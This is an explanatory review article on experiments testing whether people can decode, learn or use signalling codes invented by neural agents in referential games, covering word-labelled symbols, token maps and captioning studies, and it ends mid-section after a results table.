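# Human experiments on decoding and using codes invented by neural agents

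## How agents come to invent codes, and how people are tested on them

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which neural networks develop their own signalling system while learning to solve a task together. The networks, which researchers call agents, start with signals that mean nothing. They earn a reward when the task goes well, and over many rounds of training the signals acquire meanings. Work of this kind with deep learning began in 2016 and 2017, and one of its long-standing aims is to build machines that can communicate with people as well as with each other. A small number of experiments have tested whether people can read these codes, learn them or use them alongside the agents.

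### The referential game

Many of these codes come from the referential game, in which a sender sees a target and sends a message, and a receiver uses the message to pick the target out of several candidates. The game descends from one that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 to explain how individuals could arrive at a common language from signals with no "intrinsic meaning at the very beginning" (*Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, 2011). Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues surveyed 181 publications on the subject in *Emergent Language* (2024) and found that referential games were the most common type.

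A toy version has two agents (a sender and a receiver), four objects (a cup, a key, a leaf and a shoe) and four symbols (1, 2, 3 and 4). In each round the sender sees the target, say the key, and sends one symbol. The receiver sees that symbol and all four objects, but does not know which object is the target, and picks one. If it picks the key, both agents get a reward of 1, and otherwise both get 0. The objects that are not the target, here the cup, the leaf and the shoe, are called distractors.

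At first the sender picks symbols at random and the receiver guesses, so they succeed in about one round out of four. If the sender happens to send 3 for the key and the receiver happens to pick the key, training makes both choices slightly more likely next time. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses a simple model of this process, in which each player makes a choice by drawing a ball from an urn. The more balls there are for a choice, the more likely the player is to make it, and rewards change the mix of balls. Neural agents adjust the weights of a network instead, but the effect is similar. After enough rounds the agents might use 2 for the cup, 3 for the key, 1 for the leaf and 4 for the shoe, and succeed every time.

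Researchers vary almost every part of this setup. Denamganaï and Walker (2020), in *ReferentialGym*, list the main options: the sender may see the distractors or only the target, the message may be one symbol or a sequence, and the receiver may or may not be able to reply before choosing.

### Why a bare symbol tells a stranger nothing

The toy agents could have settled on a different code and done just as well. Let s(o) be the symbol that the sender uses for object o, and let r be the receiver's rule for turning symbols back into objects. A code is perfect if r(s(o)) = o for all four objects. Suppose the sender shuffles the symbols with any shuffle π, so that it sends π(s(o)) in place of s(o), and the receiver undoes the shuffle before applying r. The receiver then gets r(π⁻¹(π(s(o)))) = r(s(o)) = o, so the score is unchanged. Four symbols can be arranged in 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways,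 so there are 24 perfect codes. With two objects and two symbols there are two, and with ten of each there are 3,628,800.

All of these codes earn the same reward, so chance events early in training determine which one the agents adopt. In *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, Zubek, Korbak and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023) attribute to the philosopher Brian Skyrms the view that meaning arises when agents converge on one of several possible signalling systems.

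A person who takes the receiver's role with no history of play sees only the symbol 3 and the four objects. Among the 24 codes, 3 means the cup, the key, the leaf and the shoe in six codes each, so any guess has a one-quarter chance of being right. A cleverer person will do no better, because there is nothing to reason from. Anyone who reliably beats that figure must have had something more than the symbol, perhaps practice with the code or an anchor, which is something that ties the code to what people already know, such as an English label, a labelled map or a visual likeness.

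Agents typically send one-hot tokens, which also give a person no clue about which symbols have related meanings. A token is one item from the finite set of signals an agent can send, and a one-hot token is a list of 0s and a single 1. The toy agents' symbols would be (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). Any two of these are the same distance apart, √2, so learning that 3 means the key gives no hint that 2 or 4 means something similar. Printing the tokens as numerals suggests an order that the code does not have. Some later experiments instead used prototype tokens, which are learned points in a continuous space where neighbours can have related meanings.

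Other machines face the same problem as people. Agents usually learn through self-play, interacting only with each other or with copies of themselves. This works well for finding some perfect code, but *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) notes that there is "no guarantee" that two independently trained agents will arrive at compatible conventions. Researchers test compatibility through cross-play, pairing a sender from one training run with a receiver from another. In the toy game, if all 24 codes are equally likely, two separate runs produce the same code one time in 24. In nine cases out of 24 they agree on no symbol, and the mixed pair scores zero. The average score is 25%, the same as guessing. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) notes that the tokens in symbolic channels are nearly interchangeable, so separately trained populations can end up with codes that are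 equally good but mutually unintelligible.

The argument holds only if the symbols are interchangeable. If some signals take more effort to send and some meanings come up more often, a code that gives low-effort signals to frequent meanings scores higher than other codes, and a stranger could in principle work out part of it. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) uses these two features, which most referential games lack, to let independently trained agents coordinate on their first attempt.

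The chance level, or the accuracy of random guessing, is one quarter in the toy game. It depends on how many candidates the person sees, and is 50% with two and 10% with ten. In one well-known game that Denamganaï and Walker describe, the receiver chose among a target and 127 distractors, which puts chance below 0.8%. A score of 40% would be below chance with two candidates but far above it with 128. The number of trials also matters, because someone guessing between two pictures will get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time. A short test can therefore make a guesser appear to understand the code.

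### Perfect scores from codes that people could not read

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) argued in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* that human-interpretable language does not emerge automatically among neural agents, although several early papers had reported it emerging without human supervision. They trained two agents on Task & Talk, a question-and-answer game related to the referential game. One agent, A-BOT, sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent, Q-BOT, cannot see the object but has to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. The agents exchange single symbols over two rounds, with Q-BOT going first, and then Q-BOT gives its answer. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, repeating this under three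 sets of restrictions.

| Symbols for Q-BOT / A-BOT | A-BOT's memory between rounds | Both attributes right, training objects | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 / 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 / 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 / 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

(A blind guess at both attributes would be right 1 time in 16, or about 6%.)

When the agents had 64 symbols each, A-BOT mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Some objects had more than one pair. For example, both 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 stood for the filled red triangle. When Q-BOT had 3 symbols and A-BOT had 12, there were enough for the three attributes and twelve values, but the meaning of A-BOT's symbols changed with the question and the round. The code became regular only when the researchers cut A-BOT down to four symbols and wiped its memory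 between rounds. Q-BOT then used Y to ask about shape, X about colour and Z about style, and when the question was about colour, the answer 1 always meant blue.

The agents scored 100% on the training objects with all three codes, so their success doesn't indicate whether a person could follow a code. This is the main reason to test people. Kottur and colleagues did not do so, and instead judged interpretability themselves by reading dialogues with the objects and tasks in front of them. Their term "interpretable" therefore means that a researcher with full records can write a glossary for the code. A stranger without the glossary would be lost even with the regular code, since nothing about the letter Y suggests shape. The regular code should be much easier to learn, because it has 3 questions and 12 answers to remember instead of an entry for every object, but only an experiment with people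 can test that prediction.

Later papers make the same complaint. In *The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020), van der Wal and colleagues described the agents' languages as "not human-interpretable" and pointed to a lack of tools for analysing them. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) calls interpretability and alignment with human understanding "a notable gap in the literature".

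Tests with people have remained rare. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, sorted 232 papers by application and listed six (2.6%) under interaction with humans. This is only a rough guide to the number of human experiments, because one of the six is about machine translation between emergent and human languages, and the list leaves out the first crowdsourced guessing test. In that test, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had people match a word attached to an agent's symbol with a picture, and the review files the paper under semantics. Still, the order of magnitude is probably right. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, likewise found that most of the literature uses only artificial agents, with "a few notable papers"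 on mixed teams. One reason, Boldt and Mortensen suggest, is that studies with human participants are harder to run.

### Three ways to test a person

The simplest test is zero-shot: people see a message and guess what it refers to, with no practice beforehand. According to the relabelling argument, people should score at chance on a bare symbol, so a guessing test measures the effect of whatever anchor the researchers or the training method supplied. Much depends on what people see on the screen, including the distractors. In the studies that Boldt and Mortensen describe, people saw either a message's position on a labelled map or a sketch drawn by an agent. A goat is harder to pick out from sheep and cows than from bikes and eggplants, so a high score against easy distractors may only mean that people identified the rough category.

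In a learning test, people get feedback and the researchers track how their accuracy changes. In the toy game, telling a person what one symbol means cuts the 24 possible codes to 6, a second symbol cuts them to 2, and a third leaves only one. A person who hears only "right" or "wrong" after choosing among the four objects will make at most six mistakes if they have perfect memory and try the objects in the same order for every symbol. They will make none on the symbol for the first object in that order, and at most one, two and three on the symbols for the second, third and fourth. Real learners forget, and real codes are larger, so regular structure should help.

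Researchers can test whether people have learned a structure or memorised a list by asking them about meanings they have not seen. Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) did this in *Shaping Shared Languages*, using made-up words such as "watopo" that came from the researchers rather than from agents. Their 45 participants learned 15 random pairings of word and meaning through exposure, guessing and labelling. After using the words with a partner, they labelled 27 meanings, 12 of them new.

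That middle stretch is an example of the remaining kind of test, in which a person plays the game as a partner. Thirty of the participants played with each other and 15 played with a large language model. A person can be the receiver, who has to interpret the agent's signals, or the sender, who has to produce signals that the agent will interpret correctly. An agent trained by self-play has only dealt with messages from its training partners.

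People in laboratory communication games normally take turns at both roles, but neural agents seldom do. Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, tabulated 15 experimental set-ups with neural agents and found only one in which agents alternated between speaking and listening. In the others, the sender and the receiver were separate networks. A person who plays both roles with such agents needs two different machine partners, and may do well with one and badly with the other. The score measures how well the pair does together, so a failure could come from either the person or the agent. Only the person can adapt if the agent's weights stay fixed during the session. If the agent keeps learning, both can adapt, but the code they end up with may no longer be the one that the agents invented.

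## Guessing a picture from a word attached to an agent's symbol

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni reported the first crowdsourced guessing test in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, which circulated from 2016 and was published in April 2017. People saw an English word in place of an agent's symbol and chose between two pictures. They chose correctly in 68% of cases, against 50% by chance. What that figure measures depends on how the agents' code developed and where the words came from.

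### The code before the words

The agents played a referential game in which both saw the same two photographs and the sender chose one symbol from a list of 10 or 100. The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and covered 463 everyday concepts such as cat, apple and car. A vision network already trained to classify photographs turned each picture into a list of numbers for the agents, so the system contained some human knowledge about which things look alike before the agents exchanged any symbols.

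After training, the agents won 99% or 100% of their test games. The number of symbols they used depended on the sender's design. A sender built to compare the two pictures feature by feature used up to 58 of its 100 symbols. A more generic sender used only two symbols for all 463 concepts and still won 99% of the time.

A rough division between living and non-living things, which the researchers thought the two symbols marked, can't fully explain the agents' success. With any division into two fixed groups, both pictures will be in the same group in at least about half of random pairs. The receiver would have to guess in those rounds, so the agents would win at most about 75% of games. To reach 99%, the sender must have used its symbols to compare the two pictures. Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016), in *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, had already found an earlier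 pair of agents doing this. In that study, the sender's choice between two symbols depended on low-level properties of the two pictures, such as whether one number in the picture's description was higher for the target than for the distractor. Lazaridou and her colleagues called this "cheating" and expected that agents would need some grounding in natural language before they could communicate with people.

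A comparative code like this is very hard for a person to read, because no English word means "more of feature 3 than the other picture". Codes with more symbols looked more promising, and the 2017 paper concluded that the symbols seemed to capture general properties of objects. The researchers' view changed here too. In a later survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) called the evidence mixed. One reason was that Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, had rerun the game without people and found that the agents could communicate about images of pure noise.

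### Tying the symbols to English

To make the code readable, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni trained the sender on a second task. It spent half of its time playing the game as before and the other half labeling ImageNet pictures, choosing from 100 labels that each corresponded to one of its 100 symbols. They took the idea from AlphaGo, the Go program that combined self-play with learning from human games.

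Suppose symbol 17 corresponds to "dolphin". The labelling task trains the sender to output 17 for photographs of dolphins. Both tasks use the same layer of the network, so the sender also becomes more likely to send 17 in the game when the target is a dolphin. The receiver never does any labelling, but it learns from playing that 17 goes with dolphin-like pictures. Many codes would work equally well in the game, and labelling favours the one whose symbols correspond to English words.

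The researchers measured the effect on the code with purity, a standard score for how well a set of groups matches a set of known categories. They assigned each object to the symbol that the sender used most often for it, and then checked the resulting groups against 20 broad categories such as mammal and weapon. If the objects under one symbol are a cow, a horse, a sheep and a gun, three of the four are mammals, and the purity of that group is 75%. For the whole code,

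purity = (1/N) × Σₖ max_c n(k, c),

where N is the number of objects and n(k, c) is the number of objects from category c under symbol k. A code with a separate symbol for every object would score 100% without having grouped anything, so purity tends to rise with the number of symbols in use. The researchers therefore also calculated the purity of random codes that used the symbols as often as the agents did.

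| Training (same sender design, 100 symbols available) | Symbols used | Purity | Purity of a random code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 38 | 41% | 18% |
| Game only, with each agent seeing a different photograph of the same kind of object | 43 | 45% | 24% |
| Game and labelling | 88 | 70% | 33% |

Labelling raised purity by 29 points, from 41% to 70%. About half of that increase comes from the larger number of symbols, since the random code also gained 15 points. The margin over the random code still grew from 23 points to 37, so the symbols matched human categories more closely.

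A more direct check is how often the sender used the English names correctly. In 632 test pairs, the target was an object with one of the 100 labels. The sender sent the symbol for the correct label in 47% of these pairs, compared with 1% for a random choice. In the other 53%, it sent a different symbol even though the correct one was available, so a person who took the word literally would have had the wrong name, though perhaps often a helpful one. The agents still won almost all of their games, because the game rewards any symbol that separates the target from the distractor. If the target is a cat and the distractor is a truck, the names of many other animals would work just as well.

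### The crowd test

The code that people saw in the crowd test came from another training run, so the figures of 88 symbols, 70% and 47% do not describe it. The sender did the same labelling task with ImageNet pictures, but the agents now played the game with pictures from ReferItGame, a collection of photographs with descriptions that people wrote during a game. One player described a marked object and the other had to click on it, according to the survey *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020). The players produced 130,525 descriptions of 96,654 objects in 19,894 photographs. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni cut marked regions out of the photographs and paired them at random, one as the target and the other as the distractor. The agents again learned to win every time, but now used all 100 symbols.

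The researchers took three pairs of pictures for each symbol, all from games the agents had won. Two symbols had only two suitable pairs, so there were 298 pairs in total. On the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, participants saw the two pictures and the English label for the sender's symbol, and picked the picture that seemed most related to the label. Each pair received 10 ratings, for a total of 2,980.

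Very few of these words could have been literal names for what the pictures showed. The original ReferItGame descriptions contained any of the 100 labels in only 25 of the 298 pairs (8%). One reason is that the sender's labels named discrete objects, whereas the collection focuses on "stuff" such as sky, water or grass, a focus that *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions* (2015) criticises. The descriptions are also short. They average 3.4 words according to *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model* (2015), and there are about 1.35 descriptions per object, so each region has fewer than five words in which a label could appear. The figure of 25 is probably an undercount, because a description such as "animal on left" would not match even if the sender had a label for that animal. Still, for most pairs the sender had no correct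 word to send, and could at best send one related to the target.

People picked the target in 68% of cases. If each rating counts as a case, that is about 2,030 correct choices, compared with 1,490 expected from guessing. Someone who saw the connection in 36% of the pairs and guessed in the others would get the same score. Even if people got all 25 pairs with a matching description right, they must have scored at least 65% on the other 273, so those 25 pairs can't account for the result.

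The researchers also fitted a logistic regression that used the target picture to predict which picture a participant chose. It included terms for individual participants and words, because ratings from the same person or for the same word tend to be similar. The link between target and choice was very strong (z = 16.75, p < 0.0001). That z-value may be too high, because the model had no term for the picture pair, and ten people's choices between the same two pictures are not independent tests of the code. But even under the much more cautious assumption that each of the 298 pairs is a single observation, 68% is about six standard errors above 50%. Participants therefore did better than chance, though the small p-value doesn't mean that 68% is a high score.

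### Dolphin for the sea, fence for the land

In one pair, the sender sent "dolphin" for a picture of a stretch of sea, and all 10 participants chose the right picture. In another, it sent "fence" for a patch of land, and 8 of the 10 were right. The researchers compare this to metonymy, in which a speaker refers to a thing by the name of something associated with it, as when "the crown" means the monarchy. Participants very often chose correctly when the sender made this kind of link.

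The sender probably chose "dolphin" because of how the pictures look. Photographs of dolphins usually contain a lot of water, so a network that learns to label them also learns to connect the symbol with the look of water. When the target is a patch of sea and the distractor is something on land, the symbol for "dolphin" separates them well. A person reaches the same picture by knowing where dolphins live. The sender didn't need that knowledge, and nobody tested whether it had anything like a concept of the sea.

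Having only two pictures to choose from also makes this sort of guess much easier. A participant who sees "dolphin" only has to judge that the sea is a better match than the other picture, without working out that the word means the sea. The same word would be nearly useless for choosing among ten coastal scenes.

Someone guessing at random would get 10 out of 10 about once in a thousand tries, so "dolphin" is almost certainly a real success. "Fence" is weak evidence on its own, because guessing would produce a score of at least 8 out of 10 about 5.5% of the time, or for around 16 of the 298 pairs. The researchers picked these examples by hand and did not count how many of the successful pairs involved metonymy, so its share of the 68% is unknown.

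### How much of the 68% belongs to the code

Participants saw an English word in place of the agent's symbol. If they had seen "17" instead of "dolphin", they should have scored about 50%, by the relabelling argument, so the 18 points above chance depend entirely on the English words. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni wrote that the test was essentially the same as replacing the trained receiver with a person, but the receiver had learned its symbols over thousands of games, while the person was reading a translation.

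For most pairs, the labelling task gave the sender no correct name, and the reward did not encourage it to choose a word that people would find fitting. If it had chosen words arbitrarily for these pairs, people would have scored close to 50% on them. They scored at least 65%, so the sender seems to extend words to new pictures partly as people do. Some of that similarity probably comes from the vision network, which had learned from human labels which pictures look alike.

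Selecting only won games probably had little effect on the score, because the agents won nearly all their games. Because of this selection, the receiver was right on all 298 pairs, whereas people were wrong in 32% of cases, so translating the symbols into English seems to have lost some of their information. Taking three pairs per symbol may have affected the score more, because it gave the sender's rarely used symbols the same weight as its common ones. The 68% is therefore an average over the vocabulary, and people might do better or worse in ordinary games, where common symbols come up more often.

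The most serious gap is that the experiment had no comparison group. The researchers could have taken a code from agents that only played the game, named each symbol after the object it most often appeared with, and shown people those names. If people had scored 68% with these too, a glossary written afterwards would work as well as the labelling task. The researchers could also have tested a sender that only learned to label pictures and never played the game. It might well call the sea "dolphin" too, because that is the nearest label it has. If people did equally well with its words, the game would not have contributed to their success, and the experiment would be about how people interpret an image classifier's mistakes.

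The study is thus better evidence about people than about invented codes. It shows that people can use a loosely related word to pick one of two pictures when they know that one of them is meant. Lazaridou and Baroni later described the agents' words as "generally interpretable by humans", but people scored only 68% with two options, so the original paper's phrase, "far from perfect", is more accurate.

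### Later tests with human guessers

The crowd test seems not to have been rerun in published work, but several later experiments supply parts of what it lacked. Some researchers extended the mixed training from single words to sentences. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017), the sender also learned to write captions, because "red" could still mean blue in a code that only matched the statistics of English. Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, combined game rewards with 5,000 human captions and had the agents practise with a growing set of partners. These agents did better with human partners than agents trained by earlier methods. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (2021) returned to the two-picture test, replacing named symbols with tokens whose positions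 carry meaning.

Other experiments started with a captioning system that already wrote English and trained it to help a receiver find the right picture, which allows captions to be compared with and without this training. *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (2018) used a two-picture test in which five crowd workers judged each pair, and counted how often at least three, four or five of them were right. The preferred threshold was at least four, which five people guessing at random would reach 19% of the time. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) reports that people were more accurate on this kind of test the more weight the training put on telling the two pictures apart.

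*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest comparison. Participants chose among ten similar-looking pictures, so the chance level was 10%. They were right 36.2% of the time with captions from the original system and 47.6% after the same system had been trained on the game. Captions written by people gave 42.8%, but these were a weak baseline because they were texts attached to images on the web and often made little sense away from their page. The adjectives most typical of the human captions included "new" and "other", while those most typical of the game-trained captions were mainly colours. Training on the game made the messages easier for people to use, which the 2017 test could not show. But the system started out with fluent English, so the result is only weak evidence about codes that agents invent from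 nothing.

People can fail to understand a machine's message even when it is in English. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) gave people and a neural receiver the same machine-written captions and had them pick the matching picture from ten nearly identical video frames. People got 12.8% right, barely above chance. The researchers had balanced the set of pictures so that the neural receiver would score 50%. With captions that people had written for the task, people scored 54.3% and the neural receiver 16.3%. The captioning system did not have access to the other frames, and its captions looked vague and often inaccurate to a human reader. The receiver still used information in them that people could not see, and the researchers could not explain what it was. The 2017 participants may have missed something similar in the 32% of cases they got wrong.

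Limiting the sender to one word can also reduce accuracy, at least between machines. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had AI models that process images and text play the game with ten pictures. GPT-4o's accuracy on computer-generated scenes of simple shapes was 88% with a five-word limit and 50% with a single word, but on everyday photographs it hardly changed (92% and 91%). Some of the drop may be due to invented words. When limited to one word, GPT-4o made one up for between 14% and 64% of targets, depending on the set of pictures. A person could probably work out what "Surfdog" means, but "blorple" would be no more useful to them than a bare symbol.

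## Placing an unlabelled token on a map of labelled ones

People in the 2017 crowd test could interpret the agents' symbols only because each one came with an English word. In *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021) instead showed people a token as an unlabelled dot on a map where other dots had English labels, and asked which of two pictures the dot referred to. People were right 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

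The labelled dots are still an anchor, but they reveal less than a word does, because a person has to work out the new token's meaning from its position. That is possible only if the agents place related meanings near each other. One-hot tokens are all the same distance apart, so a person can't infer their meanings this way.

### Tokens as points in a space

The researchers' agents used prototype tokens. A sender produces one in three steps:

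p = f(O)

d = one-hot(argmaxᵢ [gᵢ + log pᵢ])

t = d × T

O is what the sender observes, such as a photograph. The network f turns it into p, a list with one probability for each token (the paper calls them logits, but the formula treats them as probabilities). The next line adds a random number gᵢ to the logarithm of each probability and chooses the token with the largest result. The choice, d, is a one-hot list. T is a table with one row of coordinates per token, and multiplying d by T picks out the chosen token's row. An ordinary one-hot agent would send d instead.

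Suppose a sender has three tokens, with the coordinates (0.1, 0.2) for cats, (0.2, 0.1) for dogs and (0.9, 0.8) for trucks. Given a photograph of a cat, it computes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whose logarithms are −0.36, −1.61 and −2.30. Adding the random numbers 0.3, 0.1 and 1.2 to these logarithms gives −0.06, −1.51 and −1.10. The first sum is the largest, so d = (1, 0, 0) and the sender transmits (0.1, 0.2). The cat token is 0.14 away from the dog token and 1.0 away from the truck token.

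The random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win with exactly its own probability. The harder problem is training. A tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the winner the same, so the training algorithm can't tell which way to adjust the network. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offered a way round this. The agent sends the winning token, but when the algorithm calculates adjustments it uses a smooth version of the choice, in which every token gets a share:

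yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the shares are spread. With τ = 1, the value used in the experiments with people, the shares in the example are 0.63, 0.15 and 0.22. Small changes in the network change the shares a little, so training can proceed. Training also adjusts the coordinates in T, so the tokens can move while the agents learn.

### Why related meanings end up close together

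These equations don't make the positions meaningful. By the relabelling argument, swapping the cat and truck tokens would do no harm as long as messages arrive intact. The researchers changed this by adding noise to the messages and penalising some mistakes less than others.

With noise, the receiver gets a point near the one the sender chose. In the agents that later supplied the maps, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. A receiver deciding between the example's cat and dog tokens would then be wrong about 36% of the time, but it would confuse cat with truck less than 1% of the time. The agents can't avoid such errors by spreading the tokens out, because the researchers kept all tokens inside a square with sides of 1. Ten points in such a square can't all be more than about 0.42 apart, and even at that distance noise would cause a wrong choice between two neighbours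 about 15% of the time. Some tokens therefore have to be close together, and the agents do best if those are the ones whose confusion does little harm.

The paper shows this effect in a small simulation with three tokens. Confusing the first two doesn't reduce the reward, but confusing either of them with the third loses all of it. With one-hot tokens, the average reward was 0.91 out of 1. When the researchers gave the first two tokens the same position, farther from the third, the average rose to 0.96. One-hot tokens do well when all mistakes are equally bad, all tokens are equally common and there are as many dimensions as tokens. Many academic experiments meet these conditions, as the researchers point out, but real tasks often don't.

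Trained agents found such arrangements without help. In one test, a sender had to direct a receiver to one of nine landmarks, arranged in three groups of three. The penalty was smaller for ending up at a neighbouring landmark than for going to the wrong group. The agents learned to use tokens that were close together for landmarks in the same group, and under noise they did better than one-hot agents (a median reward of −100 against −132). In another test, the researchers replaced the sender's message with the midpoint between two tokens. The receiver often went to the midpoint between the two places those tokens stood for, even though no sender had ever transmitted that message.

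For the experiments with people, the researchers switched to small photographs from CIFAR10, which has ten classes: six of animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and four of vehicles (plane, car, ship and truck). The sender saw a picture, and the receiver had to choose between it and a distractor from another class. Both agents got a reward of 1 for the right picture, 0.75 if the receiver confused two animals or two vehicles, and 0 if it confused an animal with a vehicle.

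This reward makes the distinction between animals and vehicles far more valuable than all the others. If the game draws classes evenly, the target and distractor are in different groups in 48 of 90 ordered pairs. Agents that never communicated would earn 0.675 on average, and agents that only signalled "animal" or "vehicle" would earn about 0.94. That one distinction therefore provides more than four-fifths of what the agents could gain by communicating.

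### The map test

The researchers trained five pairs of agents from scratch, each with ten tokens in two dimensions so that the tokens could be drawn on a screen. Training on the game alone was unreliable, so the researchers also used the class labels to teach the sender to pick a different token for each class. The agents therefore did not invent the whole code, but the researchers did not specify where the tokens should lie. This is a reasonable compromise for a test of whether people can read positions.

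Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw a map with eight blue dots, each labelled with the English name of its class. A red dot marked the token they had received. Two pictures appeared below the map, one from each of the two classes without a label, and participants chose the one they thought the red dot most likely referred to. The agents had trained on all ten classes, so the two missing ones were new only to the participants.

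For comparison, another group saw a map made from a version of BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text, rather than by an agent. The researchers used BERT to turn phrases containing the class names into lists of numbers, then reduced the lists to two dimensions. Words with related uses in English tend to be near each other on this kind of map.

| Source of the map | Responses | Participants | Correct |
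|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, model 1 | 294 | 36 | 49.3% |
| Agents, model 2 | 301 | 47 | 76.1% |
| Agents, model 3 | 296 | 39 | 70.3% |
| Agents, model 4 | 300 | 38 | 79.0% |
| Agents, model 5 | 305 | 38 | 74.1% |
| BERT | 597 | 55 | 65.8% |

The average over the five models is 70%, with a standard error of 5%, which is good evidence that people did better than chance. Even if each model counts as a single observation, a difference this large from 50% would arise by luck only about 2% of the time.

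The evidence that the agents' maps were better than the BERT map is much weaker. The experiment found no clear difference between them (four points, p = .073). Without model 1, the agents' average rises to 75% and the p-value falls below .0001. The researchers had a reason to treat that model as an outlier, because it never reached a high reward in training and its animal and vehicle tokens were mixed together. Someone choosing a model for practical use could have rejected it for that without testing it on people. But the researchers explain the failure after reporting the human scores, and both p-values rest on the assumption that every response is independent. All 597 responses in the comparison group concern a single BERT map, which may have been unusually clear or confusing.

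The comparison also favoured the agents, and a p-value cannot correct for that. Their reward had encouraged them to separate animals from vehicles, the distinction that every test question depended on, while BERT's training had not.

No group saw one-hot tokens, so the paper's claim that people did better with prototype tokens than with one-hot tokens rests on an assumption. The assumption is safe because the positions of one-hot tokens carry no information.

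### Animal or vehicle

Every pair of pictures in the test consisted of one animal and one vehicle, so participants could choose correctly if they knew only which of the two groups the red dot belonged to. Suppose horse and ship are the missing classes and the red dot is surrounded by dots labelled "deer", "dog" and "cat". A participant will choose the horse, and will be right, without knowing whether the dot means horse, cow or elephant.

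Earlier research on maps suggests that people would find this easy. In *Testing the First Law of Cognitive Geography on Point-Display Spatializations*, Montello, Fabrikant and colleagues (2003) showed students displays in which each point stood for a document, and asked whether document A was more similar to document 1 or document 2. With a plain background, the students generally judged the closer document to be more similar, but visible clusters could override distance. In one display, A was much nearer to document 1 but shared a cluster with document 2, and the students rated document 2 as more similar (an average of 6.4 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral). A participant in the token test could use either distance or clusters, and both would lead to the right answer if the animals form one cluster and the vehicles another.

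The result for model 1 fits this explanation. Its animals and vehicles did not form separate clumps, and people guessing from its map scored 49%. But this is only one model, and its training had failed in general, so its map may have lacked other kinds of structure too.

Participants made 21% errors even with the clearest map, which is surprising if the clusters were all they needed. Some may not have been very attentive, as the task paid three cents and took about a minute on average. Others may not have realised that nearness was meant to indicate similarity. *The effect of instructions on distance and similarity judgements in information spatializations* (2008) found that this connection is less obvious to viewers than designers of such displays commonly assume. The pictures were also tiny, and one person who described them for another part of the study mistook a horse for an ostrich.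 A few tokens may also have been on the edge of the wrong cluster. It is hard to choose between these explanations because the paper gives one score per map, not one per pair of classes.

Participants' memory of earlier questions could also have raised the scores. The researchers used four animal–vehicle pairs out of a possible 24, and the 198 people who saw the agents' maps answered between seven and eight questions each. If the missing classes were horse and ship in one question and cat and truck in the next, the second map would show a labelled dot for the horse. A participant who remembered that dot could use it when horse and ship came up again. The paper does not describe how the researchers distributed the pairs among participants, but some participants may have already seen the token with its label.

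The experiment shows that people can place an unfamiliar token in a broad category when they know the meanings of the tokens around it. This is interesting, but narrower than the claim that people understood new tokens, because the experiment provides no evidence that they could identify the class. A test with two missing classes from the same category, such as horse and deer or ship and truck, would have addressed this directly.

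There is reason to expect lower scores in such a test, because the reward was 0.75 for any confusion between two animals, so the agents gained nothing by putting the horse nearer to the deer than to the frog. Some finer order could still come from the pictures. The agents processed them with a vision network already trained to classify the same ten classes, and pictures that the network represents similarly may get similar tokens. It is unknown how much of this order the maps contained, or whether people could use it.

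### Agents reading people's captions

The researchers also reversed the roles, with people as senders and agents as receivers. For this they trained a separate set of agents, whose tokens had positions that stayed fixed throughout training. Each token was the BERT representation of a class name, reduced to three dimensions. They also gave the sending agent 100 pictures paired with the right tokens, so that it would use the token for "cat" when shown a cat.

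Each team of two agents trained on eight classes and never saw the other two, which were again one animal and one vehicle. There are 24 such pairs of classes, and the researchers trained five teams for each, or 120 in total. 51 crowd workers wrote descriptions of 500 pictures. At test time, the researchers turned a description into three numbers in the same way as the class names, and the receiver used these numbers to choose between two pictures.

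| Message to the receiver | Familiar classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| The trained sender's own token | 93% | 66% |
| The name of the class | 93% | 58% |
| A caption written by a person | 70% | 56% |
| The word "animal" or "vehicle" | 61% | 60% |

(Chance is 50% throughout.)

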